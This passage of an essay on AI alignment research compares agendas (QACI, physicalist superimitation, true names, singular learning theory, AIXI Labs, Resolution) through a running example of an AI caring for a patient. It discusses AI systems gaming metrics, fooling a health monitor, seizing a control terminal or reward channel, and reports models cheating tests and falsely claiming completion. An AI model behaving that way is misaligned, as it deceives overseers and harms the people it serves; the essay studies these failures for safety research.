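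The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few examples of good behaviour seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, most of the improvement depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. An account of inductive bias has to explain why something as trivial as length had so much influence, and the idea that models adopt good or evil goals doesn't explain it.

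Emergent misalignment is good evidence that inductive bias matters for safety in large models, but it doesn't favour any of the four programs over the others. Wentworth could say that the model has a natural concept of harmfulness, and Murfet could say that the broad solution is simpler. Neither program predicted the result, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

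### Averages, guarantees and measurements

The programs differ most on what would count as an answer. Watanabe's theory and Bushnaq's bound describe a Bayesian learner that averages over all its solutions. Kosoy wants a guarantee that holds in the agent's actual environment, whatever it is. Zhang and colleagues measure what happens in real training runs, and so does Timaeus in its experiments.

A guarantee about average behavior can still allow serious failures. AISI discusses methods that would make a system honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 1,000, a system that makes a million decisions will be dishonest in about 1,000 of them, and an attacker who learns which inputs cause the dishonesty can use them repeatedly. Kosoy's guarantees are stronger in one respect, because they cover every environment in a class. But a regret bound limits the total loss over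 many decisions, so it can also permit a single terrible decision. Ruling that out requires a solution to the problem of traps.

Researchers could test whether the Bayesian average describes training well enough. They might prepare ten datasets that can each be fit by either a narrow or a broad solution, estimate each solution's loss and LLC, and predict how often training will find the broad one. They would then train 100 networks on each dataset, varying the starting weights, learning rates and data order. If the predictions held across all these runs, Murfet's mathematics would be enough to forecast what a network learns. If changing the data order changed the outcome but not the final loss, theorists would need to describe the path of training itself. AISI similarly asks whether networks have critical periods early in training that permanently fix their biases.

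Kosoy's kind of answer would still be useful even if a forecast succeeded. If 10,000 test questions produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.03%. At that rate, a system that answers 100 million similar questions a day could fail 30,000 times. More tests without failures would lower this estimate, but they wouldn't cover questions unlike the ones tested. Covering such questions would take a guarantee for every input, which none of the four programs has for a network that people use.

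## When must the goal of alignment be written down formally?

Anyone who wants to guarantee that an AI produces good results on every input has to state what counts as a good result. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to keep one person, Maria, healthy, and defines health as a temperature between 36 and 37.5 °C, a resting heart rate between 60 and 100, and no nights in hospital. An AI that was very good at meeting this definition might keep Maria sedated in bed, and it would never send her to hospital, however ill she was.

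The definition is fully formal and still wrong, so stating a goal in precise mathematics doesn't make it a good one. Researchers disagree about when to look for a better definition. Some want one before anyone designs the AI that will pursue it, while others expect to find the goal inside a trained network or leave it to the people who judge the AI's work.

### Writing the goal first

Tamsin Leake wants the goal written down earliest. In April 2023 she announced Orthogonal, a nonprofit based in Europe, to pursue what she calls formal alignment. In this approach, researchers first write a mathematical goal that would lead to good results even if a superintelligence pursued it, then look for a system that will pursue it. Orthogonal's main proposal was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval).

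In QACI, a person receives a question stored as a string of data and has a fixed interval, such as a week, to write an answer. The formal goal describes how to locate the question and answer within any hypothesis about the universe. It then defines the answer the person would have written to a different question. An answer can include another question, so the definition can cover a very long period of reflection that nobody has to carry out. The final answer specifies what the AI should aim for.

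The formula therefore refers to a person who can think about health and happiness, rather than mentioning them itself. This keeps the goal short, but it has to pick out the right string in the right place in every hypothesis, including those where the same string also appears elsewhere. The result also depends on how well the person would reason during the imaginary weeks. Nobody could run the whole calculation, so the AI would have to estimate what its own goal is.

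Leake expected significant progress within months to years, and a mathematical version of the goal appeared on LessWrong that June. If Orthogonal could afford it, she also intended to hire researchers who would probably produce useful concepts for the goal without working on it directly. She therefore saw a use for the kind of theory that Kosoy and Wentworth want to develop first, but she didn't plan to wait for it.

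### Physicalist superimitation, step by step

Kosoy works on foundations first but keeps a formal goal in mind. Her candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), shows how her theory might eventually lead to a complete solution, though she describes the method as informal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. Most research on learning goals from behaviour aims only to do as well as the person observed, or to make fewer random mistakes. Doing much better is hard. Kosoy expects that a goal can be inferred almost perfectly only from an agent that is already close to optimal, which leaves little room for improvement. A less capable agent leaves more room, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the gains.

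The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person. It could have more sensors and more ways to act, but Kosoy finds this disappointing, because the AI would be superhuman only in its inputs and outputs. She would rather give it a faster computer, so that it can run computations the person can't.

PSI has to identify a person, such as Maria, before it can imitate her. Cameras could record what Maria does, but not what she would have done in other circumstances. Engineers would also have to decide where she begins and ends, and whether her inner monologue counts as something she does or something that happens to her. If they attached sensors to her muscles, the AI might learn a goal about the sensors rather than about her.

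Kosoy proposes describing Maria as a computation. For each hypothesis about the universe, infra-Bayesian physicalism determines which programs are running, and the agency measure determines which of those programs are agents. The AI then has to work out which agent is its user. Kosoy suggests switching it on in a room with the user, who can see everything it outputs while it watches her through a camera. Early on, the user and the AI affect each other quickly and directly, and no other agent is as closely connected to the AI. The room must contain no other agents. Kosoy compares the danger of another agent being present to *The Fly*, in which a scientist's teleporter merges him with an insect.

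The AI imitates Maria, the user, only as she was before it began to influence her, so it would gain nothing by making her easier to please. This restriction doesn't limit what the AI can infer, because the program that Maria was then already determines what she would do in any situation.

The AI next infers the user's utility function in each hypothesis, discarding any hypothesis that has no user or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, scoring the results in each remaining hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

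Suppose the AI is choosing between a strict regime of rest and diet and a more active life for Maria. In a hypothesis with probability 0.6, she mostly wants to avoid disease, and she would score the strict regime 9 and the active life 7. In another, with probability 0.3, she mostly wants to climb mountains, and she would score them 2 and 8. The remaining hypothesis contains no user, so it adds nothing to either total. The strict regime gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6, and the active life gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, so the AI chooses the active life.

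This depends on how the scores are scaled. If the first Maria's scores were doubled, the strict regime would win by 11.4 to 10.8, although her preferences would be the same. Kosoy considers a further stage, because the simple sum doesn't let possible users trade with one another. In this stage, all the possible users bargain, using the policy already chosen as a fallback, so the AI departs from that policy only in ways that benefit them. The bargaining rule doesn't depend on scale, but its fallback does, so some other part of the theory would have to set the scale.

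All this specifies what the AI should optimise, but not how it should do the calculation. Kosoy hopes a practical algorithm could approximate it, just as some learning algorithms approach the best Bayesian policy without tracking every hypothesis.

### Whose beliefs the AI should start from

Kosoy also proposes a criterion for success, by which an AI is aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can start from those beliefs and then gather more evidence, so its beliefs can become more accurate than the user's, as people might prefer. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that anaemia is making her tired. The AI starts at 50% too, but orders a blood test that is right 90% of the time. If the test is positive, the AI's probability rises to 90%, as Maria's would if she saw the result.

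An AI that started from very different beliefs might settle on a hypothesis that Maria would never accept. For example, it might conclude that it is in a simulation and should do what the simulation's makers want. Kosoy conjectures that this won't happen if the AI and the user both reason as physicalists, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. Anyone who simulated the AI's surroundings would have to simulate Maria too, so she should consider the simulation about as likely as the AI does.

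The conjecture is unproved, and Kosoy doesn't know whether people are physicalists in her sense. If they aren't, she would need a different kind of agent, one that privileges the user's point of view instead of its own. She has only an early sketch of how to formalise that.

### Computational superimitation and Kosoy's conditions

By 2026 Kosoy hoped to build a superintelligence based on computational superimitation (COSI) or a successor to it. The new name refers to computation instead of physics, although PSI already treated both the user and what she values as computations. The clearest advance in the underlying theory concerns the monotonicity principle, which prevented a physicalist agent from preferring that a computation not run. In a later review of her 2023 overview, Kosoy called this principle by far the biggest problem with the framework, and therefore with PSI, and reported a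 proposed solution. Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025.

If the solution holds up, the AI could act on Maria's wish that nobody simulate her in pain. It would still have to identify her correctly and infer her goals, and these steps are at least as hard to check.

*The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, doubts that outsiders could check them. The essay notes that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide by themselves that they have specified alignment and then try to build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied for herself and CORAL that they would build one only under these conditions:

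- The theory is much more developed.
- Theoretical work has thoroughly tested the assumptions. That means reducing them to a simple, intuitive core, studying what they imply, and connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Practical work has tested them too, on scaled-down models that researchers examine with interpretability tools derived from the same theory.
- Waiting for stronger evidence isn't feasible, because another project is about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and the other projects refuse to coordinate on a pause.

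She invited criticism and supported a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL. But without one, she wouldn't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she thinks will never come.

These conditions are far from met. In 2023 Kosoy had an informal model of PSI. She planned to develop it into a rigorous toy model, and then into one that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped for 100 years. The condition about rival projects is the most worrying, because it would apply when there was least time to find a mistake in the others. A rival could also apply the same reasoning to CORAL.

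### Waiting for true names

Wentworth thinks people don't yet understand the concepts they would need to write a good goal. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) he calls a mathematical definition a "true name" if it still works when someone optimises for it very hard. In his example, mutual information and zero correlation are both formal ways to check for leaked signals, but only mutual information is a true name.

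He starts with the obvious plan, in which people label an AI's actions good or bad and train it to do the good ones. Outer alignment fails if a nurse rates the AI on its daily reports about Maria, because training then favours reassuring reports even when Maria is unwell. Inner alignment fails if the AI learns a substitute goal, such as making patients smile, that coincided with good health only on the ward where it was trained.

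Either a true name for human values or a reliable pointer from which to work them out would address the bad ratings. To recognise an unwanted substitute goal inside the network, researchers would need true names for goals and for optimisation. These lead to questions about world models, abstraction and how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. This is why someone who starts with a practical plan for aligning an AI may end up studying abstraction.

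A commenter on the same post objected that two real signals almost certainly don't have exactly zero mutual information, and that nobody could confirm it if they did. Wentworth answered that the problem is definitions that fail to generalise, not ones that are slightly inaccurate. In his example, a device leaks 0.01 bits of information about a random 128-bit key, which leaves an eavesdropper uncertain about 127.99 bits on average. A correlation of 0.01, or even zero, would not guarantee this much uncertainty.

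Wentworth admits that people sometimes solve a problem without its true name. Markets and reputations led factories to make useful nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either, and one-time pads were obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and he doubts they could recover from similar mistakes with a powerful AI. His strictest test for a true name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect. Nobody has a definition of health that passes this test, let alone one of human values.

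### Retargeting the search

Even with a good theory of concepts, Wentworth might never write out the whole goal himself. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes using the AI's own concepts, an approach he calls "retarget the search". Researchers would find the AI's representation of the target they want and the general process the AI uses to search for plans, then connect the two so that the search aims at the target.

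Wentworth's plan assumes that the AI has suitable concepts and a search process that can accept different goals. Researchers would probably have to write the target in the AI's internal language rather than just select one concept. They would probably also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search became dangerous. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express this way than "human values". If everything worked, the AI would have the goal its developers chose, but they would still have to choose the right one. He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

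One commenter doubted that capable systems would contain such a search. A computer can't consider 10^100 plans, so most of its skill must lie in how it picks the few it does consider, and training will adapt that selection method to its original goal. Another commented that if the goal of Stockfish, a chess program, were changed from winning to ending up with as many pawns as possible, its tables of won and lost endgames would be useless.

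Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. Someone crossing a maze can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. A person at work can likewise plan a party one day and ship books abroad the next. The commenter accepted that an AI could be built this way but still expected training to produce more specialised systems. For Maria, much would depend on whether the AI's medical skill was general knowledge about bodies or a set of shortcuts for raising its training score.

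Wentworth's 2025 plan still ends with choosing a target and retargeting the search, so he has postponed the goal without dropping it.

### Knobs without settings

Murfet and his colleagues leave the goal to other methods. In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from AISI to form Resolution, whose founding statement says singular learning theory might supply "the knobs" but not "the settings". The knobs are the points in training where an intervention most influences a model's behaviour, and the settings are what that behaviour should be.

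The hope in Resolution is that scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors, will provide the settings. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They might argue about whether Maria needs an operation, and her doctor would have to judge only the arguments. The rules of the debate are formal, but the doctor decides what counts as a good answer.

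Even if game theory shows that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, training might never produce debaters who use it. Resolution plans to use learning theory to show which strategies training can reach. It hopes to prove that some methods become safe given enough training and data, under stated assumptions about the training process, but it isn't trying to prove this for neural networks themselves.

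This division of work lets Murfet make progress without deciding what people value. It also means that a complete theory of how data shapes networks would be equally useful to a developer with a bad goal.

ARC, which posed the vault problem, also studies the inside of trained networks, but its plans include a formal target. It lists "something to align to" among the ingredients it needs, and describes it as a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical. Like QACI and PSI, ARC separates the definition of a good result from any method for finding one.

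### Arguments for writing the goal early

Trying to write down a goal shows researchers which theory is missing. Kosoy says she formulated the problem of AIXI's privileged viewpoint after thinking about Paul Christiano's description of an attack on alignment methods, in which an agent comes to believe it is in a simulation. A researcher who never considered a complete method might not have noticed the problem. The usual answer is that researchers can learn this from a rough draft, and Kosoy agrees in practice, since she sketched PSI but ranks work on it below work on the foundations. The argument supports drafting a goal early much more than it supports finishing the draft.

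Another argument is that a vague goal can hide a failure until an AI optimises for it. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans for Maria, and 10 of them fool the health monitor and get the highest scores. A plan chosen at random would fool the monitor one time in 1,000, but an AI that chooses the highest-scoring plan would fool it every time. People who tested ordinary plans would probably see nothing wrong.

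*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AIs don't need long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, especially at intermediate levels of capability. Instead of choosing the best plan, an AI could choose at random from the best 1,000, as in quantilization. It would then fool the monitor only 1% of the time. Over 100 independent choices, though, the chance of fooling it at least once would be about 63%, so weaker optimisation reduces the risk from an imperfect goal but doesn't remove it.

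Researchers can also write down a smaller goal early. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* warns that alignment takes a lot of resources when it has to cover many values and principles. It instead ranks a few objectives, such as leaving the off switch usable and not closing off future options. An AI that followed the ranking wouldn't kill everyone who could use the switch, because that would close off a great many options. Such a goal might keep Maria's doctors in charge, but they would still have to know what was good for her.

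### Arguments for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that a premature formula will describe the wrong thing. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* challenges readers to write a formula that picks out a particular person. If they define the user as whoever controls a certain terminal, the AI could seize the terminal and become its own user. The essay also argues that people aren't perfect examples of any reasonably sized mathematical object, so a theory that treats a person as one will be at least slightly wrong about them.

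PSI answers the terminal problem by identifying the user from the AI's early history, so taking the terminal later wouldn't change who counts as the user. This shows how an explicit proposal can improve in response to criticism. A wrong formula also does no harm until somebody builds an AI to pursue it. But a formula can survive every objection people have thought of and still be wrong, so Kosoy wants tests on small models as well as proofs.

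Perhaps the goal doesn't need to be written as a formula. Programmers can't define a cat mathematically either, but they can train networks to recognise cats. A commenter on the essay pointed out that language models understand ordinary language, and that people can refer to a goal far more briefly in words than in mathematics. Developers already use written principles in a training method called Constitutional AI. Someone replied that further training on rewards may change how the model interprets the words. "Keep Maria healthy" could gradually come to mean whatever earned a high score for keeping patients healthy.

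The essay's own view is that the AI has to learn the goal, and must do so before it can interfere with its training. What people want varies so much between situations that an AI may have to try things out and become quite capable before it can learn to care about the right person, and by then it may already be able to interfere. Researchers can therefore put off writing the goal down formally only if they have another way to get it into the AI early enough. Wentworth's repeated retargeting during training and scalable oversight are both meant to do this, but nobody has shown that either would work in time.

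### What each program could write for Maria today

Leake could write the most complete goal. A QACI formula could define how Maria's doctor, after years of thought, would score a possible future for Maria. No existing AI could calculate the scores, and nobody could be sure that the formula correctly identified the doctor.

Kosoy would avoid formalizing "health", because PSI pursues whatever Maria wants overall. If she would rather climb mountains than live to 95, the AI should help her climb. If the goal were health alone, Kosoy could write a small model in which illness is a hidden state and a blood test gives evidence about it. But Maria's death would be a trap, so proving a regret bound would require another assumption, such as that a doctor who never makes a fatal mistake can take over any decision.

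Wentworth could write a test for whether an AI and Maria's doctors share a concept of her health, perhaps using her blood tests and what she can do in daily life as the two observables. If the doctors could work out their version of the concept from either observable to within 0.1 bits, and a variable in the AI mediated between the two observables to within 0.05 bits, then by his theorem with Lorell, someone who knew the AI's version would have at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the doctors' version. The test would help check the concept, but it wouldn't make the AI want Maria to be healthy. His selection theorems would add even less. They could help show that a competent medical AI must have learned what each drug does, but in the proofs so far, researchers supply the goal.

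Murfet couldn't write a formal statement about health itself. He would first need doctors to correctly diagnose, say, 200 patients who looked well but were seriously ill. He could then measure a model's error on those cases and estimate which training examples to weight more heavily to reduce it.

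## Idealized agents or trained networks, given the time left?

Kosoy's regret bounds apply to agents that exist only in mathematics, and Murfet's training weights to networks that Maria's doctors could already be using. Researchers who agree that alignment needs a theory can still disagree about whether it should describe idealized agents or trained networks. Their answer depends partly on how soon they expect someone to build a superintelligence.

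### The case for idealized agents

A theory of today's networks could go out of date. According to Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research, most work on interpretability and alignment assumes that AI will keep running as linear algebra on graphics chips. Later systems might run on something quite different, such as hardware modelled on neurons.

Training methods have already changed once. In 2019, when systems like AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against themselves, leading researchers were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Developers then turned to pretraining on large amounts of human text. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how this calmed some researchers, because language models learn much about human values from what people write. A theory built around game-playing networks would not have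 covered this change, and neither would a theory of ideal agents that learn only from reward.

Another argument is that the dangerous properties belong to agency itself. Any agent that receives its reward through a channel it can reach has a reason to take control of it, and any agent that learns by trial and error can fall into a trap. A theorem about all such agents would also apply to a trained network, if the network is such an agent.

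AIXI Labs, a safety organization announced in 2026 and named after Hutter's ideal agent, is an attempt to act on this. Its researchers plan to analyse risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then test their conclusions on agents built from language models. They draw heavily on Michael Cohen's safety guarantees for cautious versions of AIXI. Cole Wyeth, one of the researchers, provisionally takes what he calls a modest position, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. AIXI Labs thinks textbook reinforcement learning isn't rich enough because it assumes there are no traps.

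Kosoy wants an ideal agent that comes with an efficient algorithm. AIXI Labs thinks demanding worst-case efficiency is too restrictive, because AI works by using learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through 1,000 cities, but delivery firms have shortcuts that usually come close. AIXI Labs argues that a safety theory based on provably efficient algorithms would basically require replacing deep learning.

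All this matters only if capable AIs come to resemble the ideal. AIXI Labs believes that agents trained to act over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but admits it needs a more rigorous argument. A commenter on the announcement thought it plausible that someone could define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but saw little reason to think the AIs that companies train will approach it too.

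The commenter's reason is that AIXI treats reward as something to maximise, while developers use it as a signal of the behaviour they want. Developers have settled on pretraining followed by fairly short episodes of reinforcement learning, where the reward is hard to tamper with, partly because the signal works well under those conditions. The commenter expects them to move to longer tasks only if the signal keeps working.

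Writing in late 2026, Christiano argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is closer to how AIXI treats reward than the commenter's account suggests. Still, a model that cheats on one task is very different from an agent that plans its whole future around controlling its reward.

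### The case for trained networks

People now need to align neural networks, and a theory that can't be applied to them in time won't help. In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years but said it could take 10 to 20. If the shorter forecast is right, companies have little time to replace neural networks with anything else.

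Irving also described the kind of failure that such a theory would need to predict. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it wrote horribly racist poems when asked. The definition of an ideal agent doesn't help anyone predict this, because the outcome depended on how particular training examples had shaped the model's behavior. Murfet's program at least studies that relationship, although nobody has shown that it would have predicted the poems.

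Short timelines have also affected people on the other side. Wyeth is increasingly convinced that there may be little time left, partly because his earlier view of what language models couldn't do led to poor predictions. He is moving from curiosity-driven work on the foundations of agency towards more direct safety research.

AIXI Labs replies that even a perfect understanding of how networks generalise wouldn't settle how they should generalise. It adds that once the core problems of controlling a superintelligence are solved, the heuristic nature of deep learning may become the biggest remaining obstacle. So AIXI Labs accepts that both problems matter but disagrees with Murfet about which to work on first.

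Studying current networks may not be enough either. Irving expects an important change when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the existing evidence comes from before that change. Murfet's colleagues would have to show that patterns they find in networks with a few billion parameters still hold in a system unlike any they have tested. Theorists of ideal agents instead have to show that their results about an unlimited agent still apply to a limited one.

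People who agree that time may be short can still reasonably choose the theory that will take longer to finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory of networks would take three years and have a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, while a theory of agents would take ten years and have a 30% chance if finished in time. Superintelligence arrives either just after the third year, with probability p, or in 15 years. The theory of agents then prevents a disaster with probability 0.3 × (1 − p), which is more than 10% as long as p is below two-thirds.

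Jeremy Gillen, who works on the foundations of agency, says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He thinks delaying superintelligence is generally more important than technical research, but he sees value in continuing the research in case there is time. A successful delay would make the slower theories more worthwhile.

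Theory might also help bring about a delay. AIXI Labs hopes to convince leading scientists of the danger with rigorous arguments and surprising experiments. Irving thinks finding a fundamental obstacle to an alignment method could justify slowing down or abandoning that method. One counterexample can refute a general claim, so finding such an obstacle may take less time than solving alignment. But an argument about AIXI will persuade only people who already think it resembles the systems companies are building.

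### Resolution's portfolio

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team launched a nonprofit to pursue several theories at once. Clark's *Import AI 461* reported the launch under the nonprofit's first name, Sequent, and two weeks later Irving announced that it had been renamed Resolution. Irving is chief scientist, and Murfet and Hoogland are among the founders. By August Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had almost 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

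Resolution's founders say they don't know of any single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They are interested in scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory, and estimating very rare failures from what happens inside a model. They want researchers on these topics to work together, partly because separate organizations that exchanged ideas every six months would have time for only about five exchanges before Irving's forecast came true.

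Their main example of a useful combination is learning theory with scalable oversight, where one supplies the parameters to adjust and the other supplies their values. Learning theory might also help researchers predict when a debate will fail. For example, if training has taught both debaters that long, confident arguments win, the judge's verdict will be weak evidence of which answer is right.

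The safety guarantees that Resolution hopes to prove will depend on assumptions about the training process and won't cover neural networks themselves. Its founders plan to make up for this by changing real training to fit the assumptions as closely as possible.

A guarantee of this kind can also be too weak to use. Suppose someone proves that after n training examples, the chance of unsafe behaviour is at most 100/√n. After 10,000 examples this limit is 1, which rules out nothing. Reducing it to one in 1,000 takes 10 billion examples. For much the same reason, Kosoy insists on knowing how fast a learner improves.

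Resolution's theorems will describe an idealized training process, so it is only partly on the side of trained networks. It has also set up an agent foundations team with Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. One of the team's projects is to extend Eisenstat's theory of condensation, and another is to find better foundations for game theory. Gillen adds that joining Resolution doesn't mean they endorse all its other work.

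### What the money shows

By August 2026 Resolution had a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Of this, $108 million is the base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

Kosoy's group CORAL spent about $400,000 in the year before it applied for money to hire a third researcher. That application had raised nothing by March 2026. The base of Resolution's grant is 270 times what CORAL spent that year, although the grant may cover several years.

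The contrast shows what funders want to support, but it isn't evidence about which problem has to be solved first. Resolution expects to spend heavily on computing, both for AI research assistants and for experiments on networks, whereas two mathematicians mostly need salaries. Resolution also argues that a large organization can more easily afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models. Resolution has supported both kinds of theory since the agent foundations team joined.

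Other funders have also supported several approaches. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from AISI's Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total and also supports AIXI Labs. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, researchers could design training to fit a theory instead of waiting for a theory that fits gradient descent.

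### Does automated research favour problems that are already precise?

Automation could change the order of work more than funding does. Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. Mathematics provides good evidence for this.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the solution shows the equations can sometimes "blow up". A month later OpenAI published a large collection of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur.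 Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely long before AI solved them. Part of the Yang–Mills problem, for example, is to prove that a theory physicists use every day is mathematically sound. OpenAI announced a proof of this part in October, and five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports, they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They could still accept it because the problem has an official statement to compare the code with, whereas there is no official statement of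 what it means for an AI's concept of a tree to match a person's.

Lorell's proof about stochastic and deterministic natural latents, which he produced with language models, is a success of the same kind. But it doesn't show that natural latents are the right definition of a concept, and whether they are matters far more for Wentworth's plan.

Other programs also mix well-defined problems with questions of judgement. Kosoy asks whether two versions of her agency measure always agree to within a constant, which is precise enough to give to an AI. Deciding whether either version captures what people mean by agency is much harder to delegate. Murfet's colleagues could ask an AI to prove that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, but they would first have to decide which kind of approximation is good enough for safety. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may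 be the hardest part of mathematics, and think current models have less of the judgement this requires than the best human researchers.

So automation probably speeds up the precise parts of every program and leaves definitions as the slow part. That supports Wentworth and Kosoy's view that people should work on basic concepts early. It also weakens the case for long preparation, because researchers who can get proofs in days can try a rough definition, see what follows, and replace it if the results look wrong.

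AI may not stay bad at definitions. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But according to *Understanding AI*, this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

Even a verified proof can be less useful than it looks. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the theorem is probably true. But an engineer who used a written proof to decide which part of an AI to monitor could be badly misled if the computer had checked a different argument.

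### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp, while judging whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a superintelligence is fuzzy, and people may be systematically wrong about it. If developers use human approval to train AIs to do alignment research, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

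Errors can also be correlated. Suppose reviewers start with a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose the papers all share one assumption, and after reading them the reviewers still think it has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. The overall chance is then about 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 5%, about 50 times higher than if the papers were independent. Papers written by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

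Bowkis and colleagues already see less subtle errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

These objections apply less to proofs than to experiments, since a proof-checker's result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument sounds. But judging whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real AI is still a fuzzy task that somebody has to do. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, later helped found Resolution, so its founders know the problem well. They plan to check theories against experiments as well as proofs, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

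The paper also contains a good argument for working on Murfet's problem early. One way to get AIs to do fuzzy research well is to train them on related tasks that people can check. Developers then need to predict whether the skill will carry over, because they can't reliably grade the fuzzy work. If they hope to hand work on the other theories to AIs trained this way, they first need to understand how training generalises. The alternative is to grade the fuzzy work better through scalable oversight, but Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles correlated evidence satisfactorily.

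### What each side would have to show within a few years

AIXI Labs would have to use its theory to predict something surprising about real agents. Researchers could train language-model agents on tasks that take an hour, a day and a week, with a reward meant to signal what the developers want. If the theory correctly predicted when the agents would start pursuing the reward at the expense of what the developers want, and one of Cohen's cautious designs prevented this without making the agents useless, it would be hard to call AIXI irrelevant. If the agents kept doing what the developers want as the tasks grew longer, the commenter's objection would look much stronger.

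Kosoy has to show something different, because she wants algorithms as well as predictions. She would need either an algorithm that runs efficiently in a world with many interacting parts and still has a regret bound, or a theorem that explains the performance of a network people already use. Another proof about a tiny problem would add to the mathematics but wouldn't show that the theory can be ready in time.

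Murfet and his colleagues would have to predict failures in a large model before anyone had a test for them. They might study its training data, publish 20 predictions of unsafe behaviour and have an independent team check each one after training. To answer the worry about changing architectures, they would then need to repeat this on a network with a substantially different design, without first seeing how it fails.
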